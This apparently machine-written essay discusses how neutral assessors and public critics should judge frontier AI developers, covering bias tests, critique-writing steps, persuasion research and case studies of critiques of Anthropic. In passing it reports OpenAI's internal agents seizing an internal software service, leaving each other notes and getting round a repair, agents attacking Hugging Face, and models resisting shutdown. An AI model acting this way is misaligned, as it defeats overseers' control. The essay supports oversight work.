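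People can learn something about the industry from Elmore's standard, but they can't use it to choose between developers. If every company fails, learning that Anthropic failed doesn't help a reader judge whether Anthropic is safer than Meta. The quota of praise and blame has the same defect. To support the claim that Anthropic is the worst, a critic needs a standard that the other companies could have met and Anthropic did not.

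Critics can fairly hold a company to its own promises, but counting the broken ones can punish the wrong company. Suppose one developer makes 20 safety commitments and breaks four, another makes two and breaks one, and a third makes none. By this count, the developer that kept 16 commitments has the worst record and the one that made none has the best. Companies will learn to promise less if critics attack them mostly on this basis, though they could promise anything if critics ignored broken promises.

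An assessor can avoid both problems by asking two separate questions. The first is whether the developer does what any careful developer should, such as monitoring its internal agents, even if it never promised to. The second is whether people can rely on what the developer says. On the second question, it is right to be harder on a company that promises a great deal, particularly if governments or customers have relied on its promises.

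Some people in the field argued more broadly in 2026 against leniency toward any frontier developer. In their view, the well-meaning people inside these companies work under such strong commercial pressure that good intentions are poor evidence of good conduct. They would give credit for actions that are hard to explain without good faith, such as backing a binding law that would hurt the company's business or disclosing an incident before an outsider finds it, but not for essays, statements of concern or admissions that the company could do better.

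An assessor can use the distinction both to discount weak evidence and to credit strong evidence. Suppose half of all developers are careful. If 95 per cent of the careful ones and 90 per cent of the careless ones publish essays about safety, an essay raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to only 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of the careful ones and 15 per cent of the careless ones would disclose an incident before anyone else found it, disclosure raises the chance to 80 per cent. Ignoring that disclosure would be as serious a mistake as giving the essay much weight.

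The people who make this case also accept that pressure could reduce transparency if it fell disproportionately on the companies that disclose most. That is a real danger, because critics tend to write about what they can document. A critic is entitled to concentrate on one company because its models are the most dangerous or because it is the most likely to respond. But the critic should say so, and admit when other companies do the same thing or when nobody has checked whether they do. Otherwise, readers will take a long list of Anthropic's failures as evidence that its rivals have fewer.

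### Tests for bias

Assessors are not good judges of their own fairness, so they need tests that could reveal bias. The simplest is to have someone remove the developers' names from the evidence before anyone grades it. Koehler did something similar in his film studies, replacing titles and the names of actors, directors and writers with generic phrases, and sometimes passing over a review whose details could have identified the film. RAND, a research organisation, studied a related idea for the US National Institute of Justice, which wanted to reduce bias in expert testimony. It examined what happens when expert witnesses don't know whether the prosecution or the defence has hired them.

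Frontier AI is a small field, so anonymity is hard to preserve. Any specialist who reads about 1,200 agents and a message board will think of OpenAI. The organiser should therefore ask graders, after grading each finding, to guess which developer it concerned. If most guesses are right, the test has failed and the grades are no better protected than ordinary ones. Graders from other fields, such as aviation safety or banking, would recognise fewer incidents, though they might need help with the technical details. The organiser should also keep relevant history in the file in anonymous form, because a second failure of the same safeguard is worse than a first, and a grader who doesn't know about the first will be too lenient.

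Where anonymity is impossible, graders can swap the developers' names. A grader who called OpenAI's failure in July "grave" and the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5 "significant" could imagine that Anthropic had run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that an OpenAI model had uploaded the malicious package. Some of the grader's reasons would still apply, such as the number of agents involved and the weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The grader would have to replace a reason such as "this company is usually careful" with evidence of careful conduct, and give any other developer with the same evidence the same credit.

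Imagining the same finding about a different developer is a quick check for bias, but it is easy to cheat at. A stronger test uses invented findings, which nobody can recognise, and attaches developers' names at random. If graders are harsher when the name is xAI, the difference can only come from the name or from chance. Small panels can't rule out chance. If grades typically vary by one full grade, an organiser would need about 63 independent grades under each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias of half a grade. Five graders could get closer to that number by grading a few dozen findings each, although one person's grades tend to resemble each other and so count for less than independent ones. Graders should agree in advance to take part, and the organiser should destroy the invented findings afterwards so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

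Neither method will catch an assessor who grades fairly but then leaves claims out. To make such omissions visible, the assessor should log every claim cut from the draft, with the reason for the cut, the developer concerned and whether the claim was flattering. Suppose a draft began with 30 flattering and 30 unflattering claims, and the assessor cut three flattering and 15 unflattering ones as weak or irrelevant. The unflattering claims might have been weaker, but someone who took no part in the negotiations should reread all 18 cut claims before publication.

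The same person can check whether the draft is filling a quota of praise or criticism by covering up all the criticism and asking whether each piece of praise still belongs, then doing the reverse. Praise for a monitor that outsiders had tested would stay in. A compliment included only to soften the next paragraph should come out, and so should a complaint included only to make a favorable report look tough.

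## Writing a public critique that holds up

Critics can choose what to include more freely than assessors, because critics only have to prove a charge, while assessors have to describe the whole company. But the company's defenders will look for the weakest sentence in a critique, and if they find a mistake, other readers may remember only that.

### Six steps

The example in these steps is OpenAI's decision to resume work after responders found on 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken control of Artifactory, the company's internal software service.

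1. Choose the gravest claim that the evidence can prove. "OpenAI doesn't care about safety" is a graver charge than any about Artifactory, but no outsider can prove it. "OpenAI resumed work before it had contained its agents" is narrower, and the company's own account supports it.
2. State the standard that the developer breached, and say whether it comes from a law, a promise or ordinary good practice. Here it could be that a company whose agents have seized an internal system should have someone test the repair before they start work again. Readers who think this too strict can then dispute the standard without disputing the facts.
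3. Show the evidence, and separate facts from inferences. It is a fact that the agents had a new message board on 8 July. That OpenAI tested its repair poorly is an inference from how soon they got around it.
4. Give the developer's best explanation in words its own staff would accept. OpenAI could say that it closed the route it knew about and that the agents then found one nobody had foreseen. This is a better defence of the repair than of the decision to resume, since the agents had been leaving each other notes since May.
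5. Ask the developer to reply before publication, with a specific question and a deadline. The obvious question is what tests OpenAI ran before it let the agents continue. A good answer might defeat the charge, and the critic can report a refusal. Rep. Casar's second letter to Anthropic was effective because it listed questions from his first that the company had not answered.
6. Correct errors where readers will see them, with the date and the old wording, and say whether the main charge still stands.

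The critic should also ask for a change that the developer could actually make, so that people can check later whether it did.

### Why weak complaints can weaken a strong one

Most critics have more complaints than they need, and psychologists have reasons to advise against using them all. One is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information makes people's predictions less extreme. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes the original experiments, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published in 1981. People who learned only that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about his average grade. Their predictions were more moderate, sometimes much more moderate, when they also learned something useless, such as how many plants he kept.

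In their own experiment with 160 undergraduates, Tetlock and Boettger led some participants to expect that they would have to justify their predictions to others. These participants paid more attention to all the information, including the useless part, and let it dilute their predictions more than the other participants did. That is discouraging for anyone who writes for officials or journalists, because these readers often have to defend their conclusions.

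However, the basic effect may not be reliable. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) repeated the grade experiment with 796 people and a preregistered plan, and found no dilution. *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (Peters and Rothbart) had already argued that the result depends on which irrelevant details the experimenter picks. On this account, the details in the 1981 study made the student seem less like a typical lazy or hard-working one, and other details could have had the opposite effect. Professional auditors do seem to dilute their judgments of fraud risk, but *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) found that auditors did so less when they answered in frequencies instead of probabilities.

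A critic's minor complaints are usually relevant, though, but less serious than the main one. The best evidence on the effect of adding minor but relevant points comes from drug advertising. US rules require advertisements to list common side effects, such as dry mouth, along with dangerous ones, such as stroke. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 people. In one, 804 people heard a real 78-second commercial for an antidepressant, either complete or without the three seconds that named three minor side effects. Those who heard the complete version rated the side effects as less severe overall, even though they remembered more of the serious ones. Across the experiments, adding minor side effects lowered perceived severity by an average of 0.285 standard deviations.

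The other reason for caution is the presenter's paradox. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) argues that people who put a package together add up the value of its parts, while people who judge it tend to average them. In the first study, 11 of 12 people who imagined selling an iPod chose to include a free song download. Of 42 people who imagined buying one, those offered the iPod alone were willing to pay $242 on average, and those offered it with the song $177. According to *Too much information* (2012), a news summary of the research, a $750 fine also seemed harsher than the same fine plus two hours of community service.

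The paradox also seems to apply to arguments. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, took a US government list of ten reasons to quit smoking and cut it to the two strongest. Among 34 smokers, those who saw the short list rated their inclination to quit 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for those who saw all ten. When another 34 people imagined designing the campaign, 88 per cent preferred the long list. A similar study of reasons to exercise found the effect only among people who enjoy thinking hard about things. If that holds more widely, adding weak points to a critique will make it less persuasive, mainly to its most careful readers.

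Many of these samples are tiny, and the $65 gap between the two iPod prices is implausibly large. The drug studies are much bigger and show effects in the same direction, so the effect of weak but relevant points is probably real and modest. Nobody seems to have tested it on critiques of AI companies.

The effect also depends on what readers compare. Weaver and Garcia found in four studies (*The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*) that people average the items when they judge one package alone and add them when they see two side by side. A reader of a single critique may therefore be less alarmed by a long list than by a short one, while someone comparing lists for two companies may conclude that the longer list is worse.

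Critics do not have to leave out their minor complaints. When Sivanathan and Kakkar printed a drug's serious side effects in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, people judged the drug as severely as if the minor ones were absent. In a separate study, listing the minor side effects first or last made no significant difference. A critic with one grave charge and eight small ones should therefore do more than put the grave one first. The small ones could go in an appendix labeled as minor, or in another article.

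### Stein-Perlman on evaluation reports

Two critiques from 2025 show the choice between a narrow charge and a broad one. In June, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims about safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published test results and concluded that certain models lacked dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies rarely explained how the results supported this conclusion.

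OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's knowledge of biology. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, but did not say why or what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a human score for comparison. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's performance on three simulated networks as "generally higher" than that of an earlier model, which had already passed two of them.

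He also argued that companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation, or failing to draw out everything the models could do. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

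The first charge holds up well because it doesn't require knowing whether the models were dangerous. The standard comes from the companies, which presented the results as grounds for their conclusions. Anyone can check the charge by reading the reports, and a company could refute it by pointing to the missing explanation. Stein-Perlman also asked companies to say how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which would take little effort.

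The charge about elicitation is weaker, and he said so. He called his examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic study, and he allowed that Anthropic might have a good reason for one low score. He also questioned whether such tests matter much, since he doubted they would change companies' decisions. This candour makes the post easier to trust, but a hurried reader might think he doubted the main charge too. He could have avoided that by publishing the two arguments separately. The post also includes no replies from the companies. Their replies might have supplied the missing explanations or confirmed that the companies had none.

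### The long case against Anthropic

In November 2025 another critic published a much longer essay arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. The critic urged employees to press for stronger governance, or to consider stopping work that makes the company's models more capable. The evidence for the essay's dozens of claims varies a great deal.

| Charge | Evidence in the essay | Reply or gap |
|---|---|---|
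| Some departing staff had to promise not to criticise Anthropic, or to reveal that promise | Confirmation by someone who had signed; the company's own statement | Anthropic says it will not enforce the terms |
| Anthropic dropped a promise to plan for a pause in training, without announcing it | The wording of earlier and later policies | A company may revise its policies, so the charge depends on the lack of notice |
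| Its leaders assured investors that it would not push the frontier of AI abilities | Recollections of private conversations, some second-hand | Some employees say this was a general aim, never a commitment |
| It tried to kill SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 | Public letters and unnamed sources | An employee says it wanted a weaker bill with a better chance of becoming law |
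| A co-founder urged a congressman to override state AI laws | Unnamed sources | Outsiders can't tell what he said, or what the congressman already wanted |

The first two charges would make a strong short critique. The last one could be true and important, but readers have no way to check it. Other passages go into minor details, such as whether Anthropic's final letter on SB 1047 had the word "support" in its subject line. The essay explains that this affects how the governor's staff sort letters, but a reader who finds it petty may also take the charge about hidden agreements less seriously.

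One reader, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that the essay contained evidence of shady conduct but objected to how it presented that evidence. He said he often couldn't tell what the author knew from what the author had inferred. For example, the essay claimed that Anthropic is now "just as focused" on selling products as OpenAI. The author might have compared the two companies' staff numbers, computing power or executives' time, or might only have noticed that both sell products. The reader also asked whether "untrustworthy" meant less honest than other AI companies, than companies in general, or than some ideal. He would have preferred fewer charges, each with solid proof, followed by a separate discussion of what to infer from them.

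The author replied that a conclusion can be blunt and still be true. The author meant the essay for people who could find an innocent explanation for each incident, and asked them how likely all the incidents would be if Anthropic were trustworthy. This reasoning is legitimate, but it works only if readers know how the author chose the incidents. Someone who collects every broken promise and no kept ones could make almost any large company look dishonest. Several of the essay's lobbying charges also concern the same few people and the same bill, so they add less to the case than the same number of independent charges would.

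The objection goes too far if it means a critic should make only one charge, because a claim about trust is about a pattern, which one incident can't establish. The policy documents show that Anthropic removed a safety promise without prominently saying so at least twice. A critique that claimed only this would have been harder to dismiss than one that called the company untrustworthy. It would also have given Anthropic something specific to do, such as listing every removed commitment on the first page of each new policy.

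The author did handle one error well. The essay quoted an unnamed Anthropic employee, and readers pointed out that the quotation was another person's memory of a conversation. The author first labelled it as approximate, then removed it and apologised publicly. Corrections should be this visible, although checking the quotation before publication would have been better.

### Whether a high standard makes criticism too costly

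The reader who asked for fewer and better-proved charges acknowledged that under his standard a critic would have to spend more time justifying each inference, while the company could stay silent. Other readers thought it wrong to extend good faith to Anthropic at all. In their view, people should treat its leaders' statements like any other company's publicity, without having to gather evidence against them first.

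Critics also have less evidence than the developer does. An Anthropic employee responded to the essay by saying that he had a lot of non-public information that pointed to the opposite conclusion. He may well have had it, but neither the author nor anyone else outside the company could examine it. If critics had to rule out every explanation that secret evidence might support, they could never publish anything.

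A high standard of proof can save work if the critic also makes fewer claims. If it takes ten hours to prove a charge properly and two to sketch it, three proved charges take 30 hours and 25 sketched ones take 50. The standard demands too much only when people apply it to claims the critic can't check. A fair rule is that critics should prove whatever they could have checked and put the rest to the company as questions. For example, a critic with a good source could reasonably publish the question "Did Anthropic ask a congressman to override state laws, and if so, what did it propose instead?", and readers can draw their own conclusions if the company won't answer.

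More serious claims should also have stronger evidence. Calling a company's report confusing requires a quotation and a sentence of explanation, while accusing a named person of lying requires proof that the statement was false and that the person knew it.

### What deters critics

Some people in AI safety argue that criticism of developers is a public good that too few people have a reason to provide. Everyone benefits if a company fixes a fault, but the critic suffers any harm that comes from speaking up. Many who enter the field hope to work for a developer one day, and they expect that a reputation for harsh criticism would prevent it. Developers and a few sympathetic donors also provide much of the field's money. Employers in the field value "good judgment", a term so vague that people hesitate to express unpopular views in case they seem to lack it.

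It is hard to measure how much criticism this prevents, because nobody can count the articles people decided not to write. Stein-Perlman reported that senior people in AI safety had responded very favourably to AI Lab Watch, though he noted that he would mostly hear from people who liked it. He also wished people saw his work more as evaluation than criticism, because criticism is not automatically good.

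Legal pressure is more visible. In October 2025 NBC News found that OpenAI, then in litigation with Elon Musk, had sent sweeping subpoenas to more of its nonprofit critics than previously known. One went to the San Francisco Foundation, a 76-year-old charity. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, OpenAI was looking for links to Musk and found none. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended them, but another senior employee, Joshua Achiam, said that the subpoena to the policy group Encode "doesn't seem great".

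A company in a lawsuit may legitimately want to know whether its opponent is paying its critics. But if it demands a small nonprofit's records, the nonprofit has to hire lawyers and search its files whatever the company's motive, and others will notice the expense. Critics can reduce the risk of such a demand by publishing their funders before anyone asks. Courts could help by requiring some evidence of a link between a critic and the opponent before the company can demand the critic's private messages.

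Pressure can also be informal. Transformer quotes Steven Adler, who wrote that several people at think tanks had said their bosses might hear about it if the chipmaker Nvidia disliked what their work implied. Such accounts are hard to verify because the same pressure gives the people who share them a reason to stay anonymous.

Confidentiality agreements can prevent the people who know most about a developer from criticising it. Until 2024, some people leaving Anthropic signed agreements that barred them from criticising the company and from mentioning that they had agreed to this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, later said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on the point. A former employee replied that his had been very explicit that he could not discuss it. Such clauses mislead the public, because people hear no complaints and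 don't know that anyone is forbidden to make them. Even without such a clause, staff may prefer to say nothing after OpenAI's dismissals in 2026.

### Anonymous critics

Anonymity protects critics from most of these pressures, but it also hides their motives. One anonymous group published a series of critiques of AI safety organisations and warned readers not to assume that its members were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The warning was honest but not very useful, because readers still couldn't tell whether, for example, a member worked for a rival or had been turned down for a job at one of the organisations.

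Another writer, also anonymous, demanded that the group disclose its funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The writer argued that people have a right to face their accusers, and that the critiques mixed facts with opinion and gossip. One reader pointed out that the writer's own anonymity suggested that fear of retaliation was more widespread than it had seemed.

How much a critic's identity matters depends on whether readers can check the evidence. If an anonymous critic shows that a company deleted a promise from a public policy, readers can compare the two versions, so it doesn't matter whether the critic works for a competitor. If the critic says that managers ignored a warning in a meeting, readers have to decide whether to believe it, and they need to know whether the critic was there. Anonymous critics should therefore rely on public documents as far as they can and avoid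 judgments of character, which depend most on who makes them.

For first-hand testimony, the anonymous writer who challenged the group proposed a sensible compromise. A small panel of trusted people from different organisations would learn the critics' identities in confidence and review their credentials, funding and biases. It could then publish a statement such as "two of the three authors worked at the company during these events, and none works for a competitor". A journalist can also do this. Even a description this brief may identify someone in such a small field, so the critics should approve the wording before publication.

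### Whether firms change after public criticism

Evidence from other industries suggests that bad publicity can change what companies do. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) covers several hundred companies whose environmental records an agency had rated for investors. Companies with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from poorly rated companies that were in heavily regulated industries or could improve cheaply. Companies with poor records also have the most room to improve, so the ratings may not explain all of the difference.

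Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that when the US workplace-safety regulator issued a press release about one employer's violations, other workplaces nearby in the same industry complied better with the rules. The regulator issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a certain amount, so Johnson could compare cases just above and just below it. The regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. But the nearby employers knew that the regulator could also inspect and fine them, a power that critics of AI companies lack.

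The clearest case among AI developers concerns exit agreements. OpenAI abandoned terms that stopped former employees from criticising it after they became public in May 2024. Anthropic kept similar terms until July, when an outsider publicly disclosed them. Anthropic's McCandlish then announced that the company would not enforce them. He also said it had recently begun removing them from its standard agreements, so the criticism may have only hastened a change already under way. Even so, the announcement left former employees free to speak, and one promptly did so.

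Other cases are more doubtful. After an outsider noticed that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, the company acknowledged the change but did not restore the promise. The November 2025 essay claims that pressure from Anthropic's own staff softened the company's opposition to SB 1047, but an employee called that false in a comment on the essay.

The changes to the exit agreements resemble those Chatterji and Toffel found. The fault was specific, documents proved it, and it cost the companies little to fix. The agreements also affected employees, whom developers compete hard to hire and keep. This doesn't show that criticism could make a developer give up something expensive, such as a profitable release. Critics could help test this by naming the change they want, recording the company's practice on the day they publish, and checking it again six months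 later.

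## Dividing the work between neutral assessors and public critics

Dealing with a fault at an AI developer involves finding it, judging how serious it is, publicising it and making the developer act, and few organisations are well placed to do all four. Public critics usually need someone with inside access to check whether a fault has been repaired, and an assessor who finds one may need outsiders to press the developer about it.

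### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who finds the fact | Who judges it | Who says it aloud | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body does both jobs | Its own testers | The same body | The same body | The developer, if embarrassed enough; customers; legislators |
| Separate bodies | The assessor | The assessor grades severity; critics argue about what should follow | The assessor publishes the facts; critics press the charge | The same people, with better evidence |
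| A regulator with legal powers | Its inspectors, or assessors it appoints | The regulator, subject to appeal | The regulator | The regulator, through orders and fines |

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests models and publicises worrying results, such as models resisting shutdown, comes close to the first arrangement. Its testers and spokespeople work together, so its findings are less likely to be weakened before they reach the public. But a developer has little reason to open its records to an organisation that will use them in campaigns, so a group like this mostly has to test models that anyone can use.

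Separate bodies can gain more access to developers, but they may fail to share important findings with each other. A regulator could avoid both limited access and lost findings if it had the power to demand records and the staff to understand them. Illinois has taken a step in this direction with its audit law, SB 315, which AVERI supported and the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research. But a compulsory audit is still much weaker than an inspectorate that can go wherever it likes.

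### Why two advocates can find more than one neutral investigator

Courts divide the search for evidence on purpose. A prosecutor looks for signs of guilt, a defence lawyer looks for signs of innocence, and nobody expects either to be neutral. In "Advocates" (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole worked out when this is better than hiring one impartial investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out the model and extended it. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

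1. A legislator can tighten the rules on a developer, loosen them or leave them alone. Evidence of danger favours tightening, and evidence that the rules are needlessly strict favours loosening. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the legislator leaves the rules alone.
2. Looking for either kind of evidence takes effort that the legislator cannot observe. The legislator can see the evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract that pays for it, so any reward has to depend on the decision.
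3. A single investigator who finds evidence of danger has already changed the decision. If they keep looking and find evidence on the other side, the two cancel out and the reward disappears. The investigator does better to stop.
4. Two advocates, each rewarded only when the decision goes their way, don't have this problem. An advocate's own discoveries can never cost them the reward.

Let K be the cost of searching one side and x the chance that the search succeeds. An investigator is paid w whenever the rules change. The probability of earning w is x after searching one side and 2x(1 − x) after searching both, so the second search is worth making only if x(1 − 2x)w is at least K. An advocate whose opponent is also searching wins with probability x(1 − x), so the advocate will search if x(1 − x)w is at least K. The table assumes that each search costs $100,000.

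| | One neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed if x is 0.3 | $833,000 | $476,000 each |
| Expected payment if x is 0.3 | $350,000 | $200,000 in total |
| Reward needed if x is 0.5 | No reward is large enough | $400,000 each |

The work costs $200,000 in both columns, but the neutral investigator needs another $150,000 on average to offset the temptation to stop early. When a search is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, no payment is enough to offset it. The reward could also be influence or attention instead of money. For example, an assessor who reports a broken monitor gets a headline, but may lose it by going on to discover that a second monitor would have caught the same behaviour.

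Advocates who already care about the outcome may cost even less to hire. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, concludes that partisan agents are cheaper than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. Campaign groups benefit from this when volunteers read safety reports in their spare time.

Beniers and colleagues add that it matters whether the two advocates search at the same time or take turns. If both search at once and the critic finds evidence of danger early, the developer's advocate can no longer win looser rules and will keep looking only if there is a reward for leaving the rules as they were. But an advocate who did nothing could also collect that reward. If the two take turns, the legislator can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found, which costs less. Taking turns slows the decision, or yields less evidence if time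 is short. Government budgets often work this way, with ministries arguing for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

### Where the advocates model fails for AI

In the model, both sides have the same chance of finding what they look for. In practice, a critic of an AI company has public documents and perhaps a few former employees willing to talk, while the company has all the information. If the critic's chance of success is 0.03 instead of 0.3, the reward needed to make the search worthwhile rises tenfold, to about $4.8 million, which is more than anyone is offering critics.

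The model also assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence, but a developer can hide a great deal. Beniers and colleagues describe earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a sophisticated decision maker draws conclusions from what a party conceals, and a less sophisticated one benefits from hearing several informed parties with opposing interests. Critics outside the company are not informed parties, so adding more of them does little to replace the missing evidence.

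Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that a contract cannot reward good evidence directly, which is why their model needs advocates. But where a second team can recheck the evidence, a funder can pay a neutral assessor for accuracy, as in the Gujarat experiment. This strengthens the case for neutral assessors, because their temptation to stop gathering evidence early then matters less.

Assessors should therefore find facts that require access and that others can recheck. Critics are more useful on questions that rechecking can't settle, such as how much risk society should accept. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes between asking whether a developer is handling today's risks and asking whether it is on track to handle later ones. Studying today's risks may reveal little of consequence until shortly before the risks become severe. Studying preparedness avoids this problem but depends on contentious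 assumptions about how AI will develop. Critics can argue openly for such assumptions, but an assessor who adopts them will look partisan to anyone who disagrees.

### How fear of seeming biased can silence an honest assessor

Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that an adviser may hide the truth from someone who shares all the adviser's aims, solely to be believed next time.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an assessor is honest and a 30 per cent chance that the assessor is an alarmist who would report danger whatever the evidence. Danger and safety are equally likely to begin with, and an honest assessor truthfully reports evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. A warning then raises the official's belief in danger from 50 to 66 per cent. If the official had put the chance of honesty at 30 per cent, the same warning would have raised their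 belief in danger to only 55 per cent. An assessor who hopes to give useful advice for years therefore has good reason to protect their reputation.

Alarmists warn more often than honest assessors do, so any warning lowers the official's trust in the assessor. Trust falls from 70 to 65 per cent if the danger turns out to be real, and to 32 per cent if it doesn't. A reassuring report raises trust to 100 per cent even if it proves wrong, because an alarmist would never have written one. An honest assessor may therefore reassure the official now in order to be heard later. An official who understands this will learn less from reassurance too, and Morris proved that if the adviser cares enough about reputation, the official learns nothing from either message.

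Advisers' worry about their reputations also has benefits. It makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps the listener work out who is biased. Morris found that either benefit, or the silencing of honest advisers, could matter most, depending on the circumstances.

Two features of AI assessment make the silencing worse. In the model, the truth comes out after each round, but even a correct warning about an unlikely catastrophe will usually look like a false alarm. In the example, a warning that nobody can ever check reduces trust to 54 per cent. The model also assumes that the adviser offers no evidence. An assessor who publishes transcripts gives the official evidence to examine, so the official's trust in the assessor matters less. When a developer removes that evidence and leaves the conclusion, the official has to rely on trust again, and the assessor has more reason to choose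 mild words.

Assessors also face suspicion from campaigners, who may take a reassuring report as a sign of capture. There is no reason to expect this pressure to offset pressure from developers, particularly when only developers control access.

A declared critic has no reputation for neutrality to lose, and so can say alarming things freely. But if a critic is known to warn of danger regardless of the evidence, their warning alone should not change anyone's mind. Critics need evidence from assessors to make their warnings credible.

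### Whether radical critics help or harm moderate ones

People who favour a division of labour often also argue that outspoken critics make cautious reformers look reasonable. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect. A PauseAI volunteer, replying to a post by Buck Shlegeris, described it as a "pincer movement" in which radicals prepare an audience for moderates, though the volunteer's own reason for campaigning was to express a sincere view. But radicals might instead discredit everyone associated with their cause.

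In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both ideas in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose tactics and demands varied, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical tactics included dousing meat trucks with blood. In the climate experiment, they included damaging fossil-fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

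| Average rating of the moderate group | After moderate tactics by the other group | After radical tactics by the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal-rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate experiment | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderate groups' gain in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, and the radical groups lost support. Only radical tactics reliably helped the moderates; radical demands, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, did not. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession may have sharpened the contrast between them. The moderates in the experiments also never had to answer opponents who grouped them with the radicals, as real moderates do.

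A survey in Britain found something similar outside the laboratory. The research group Social Change Lab had the pollster YouGov question 1,415 people before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, the UN climate summit COP27 took place at the same time and may explain part of the overall rise. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, and there were signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming slightly more hostile.

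Other studies had different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, with no gain for a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement. The most consistent result is that extreme protests reduce support for the radicals who stage them, and any benefit to moderates is small, if it exists.

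Little of this applies to how METR and PauseAI affect each other. Most critics of AI developers use moderate tactics such as articles, rallies and lobbying, and in the experiments radical demands made little difference without radical tactics. The studies also measured sympathy for campaigners, whereas an assessor needs people to believe its findings.

Threats of violence could give developers a reason to restrict access for all outsiders, including assessors. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a member of the campaign group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

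### ControlAI's case against evaluation bodies

Some critics would rather have fewer assessors than a better division of labour. In 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued that organisations such as METR, Apollo and UK AISI do more harm than good and that donors should stop funding their expansion. The adviser gave three reasons.

The first concerns the theory of change, or how test results are supposed to make anyone safer. Discovering a dangerous ability helps only if someone stops the developer from using the model. The adviser argued that no law required this, that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to delay a model, and that evaluation took money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

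Defenders replied that laws already exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped pass some of them. They also argued that legislators hesitate to require tests nobody has developed, so somebody has to develop them first. Illinois's law supports this reply, since it requires the kind of outside audit that AVERI had spent months promoting. But an audit requirement doesn't forbid a developer to release a dangerous model, and laws that would do so are still mostly missing. The claim that evaluation has changed nothing is too strong, because developers have fixed problems that government testers found before release. It's unclear whether the money would have done more good in campaigning, and neither side offered evidence.

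The second part concerns the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about almost everything else. The adviser argued that in this situation a company should have to prove that its research is safe. Evaluators reverse this burden by letting the company continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. UK AISI accepts that its tests cannot establish that a system is safe.

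The default rule for releasing models can matter more than the quality of the tests. Suppose that ten models in every 100 are dangerous, and that tests expose six of the ten. If companies may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they release four dangerous models and all 90 safe ones. Now suppose companies must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and that 45 safe models and, by mistake, one dangerous model pass. The public then faces one dangerous model instead of four, but loses the use of the other 45 safe ones. Someone who fears extinction will accept that loss, but not someone who thinks the worst case is a week of disruption at a software company.

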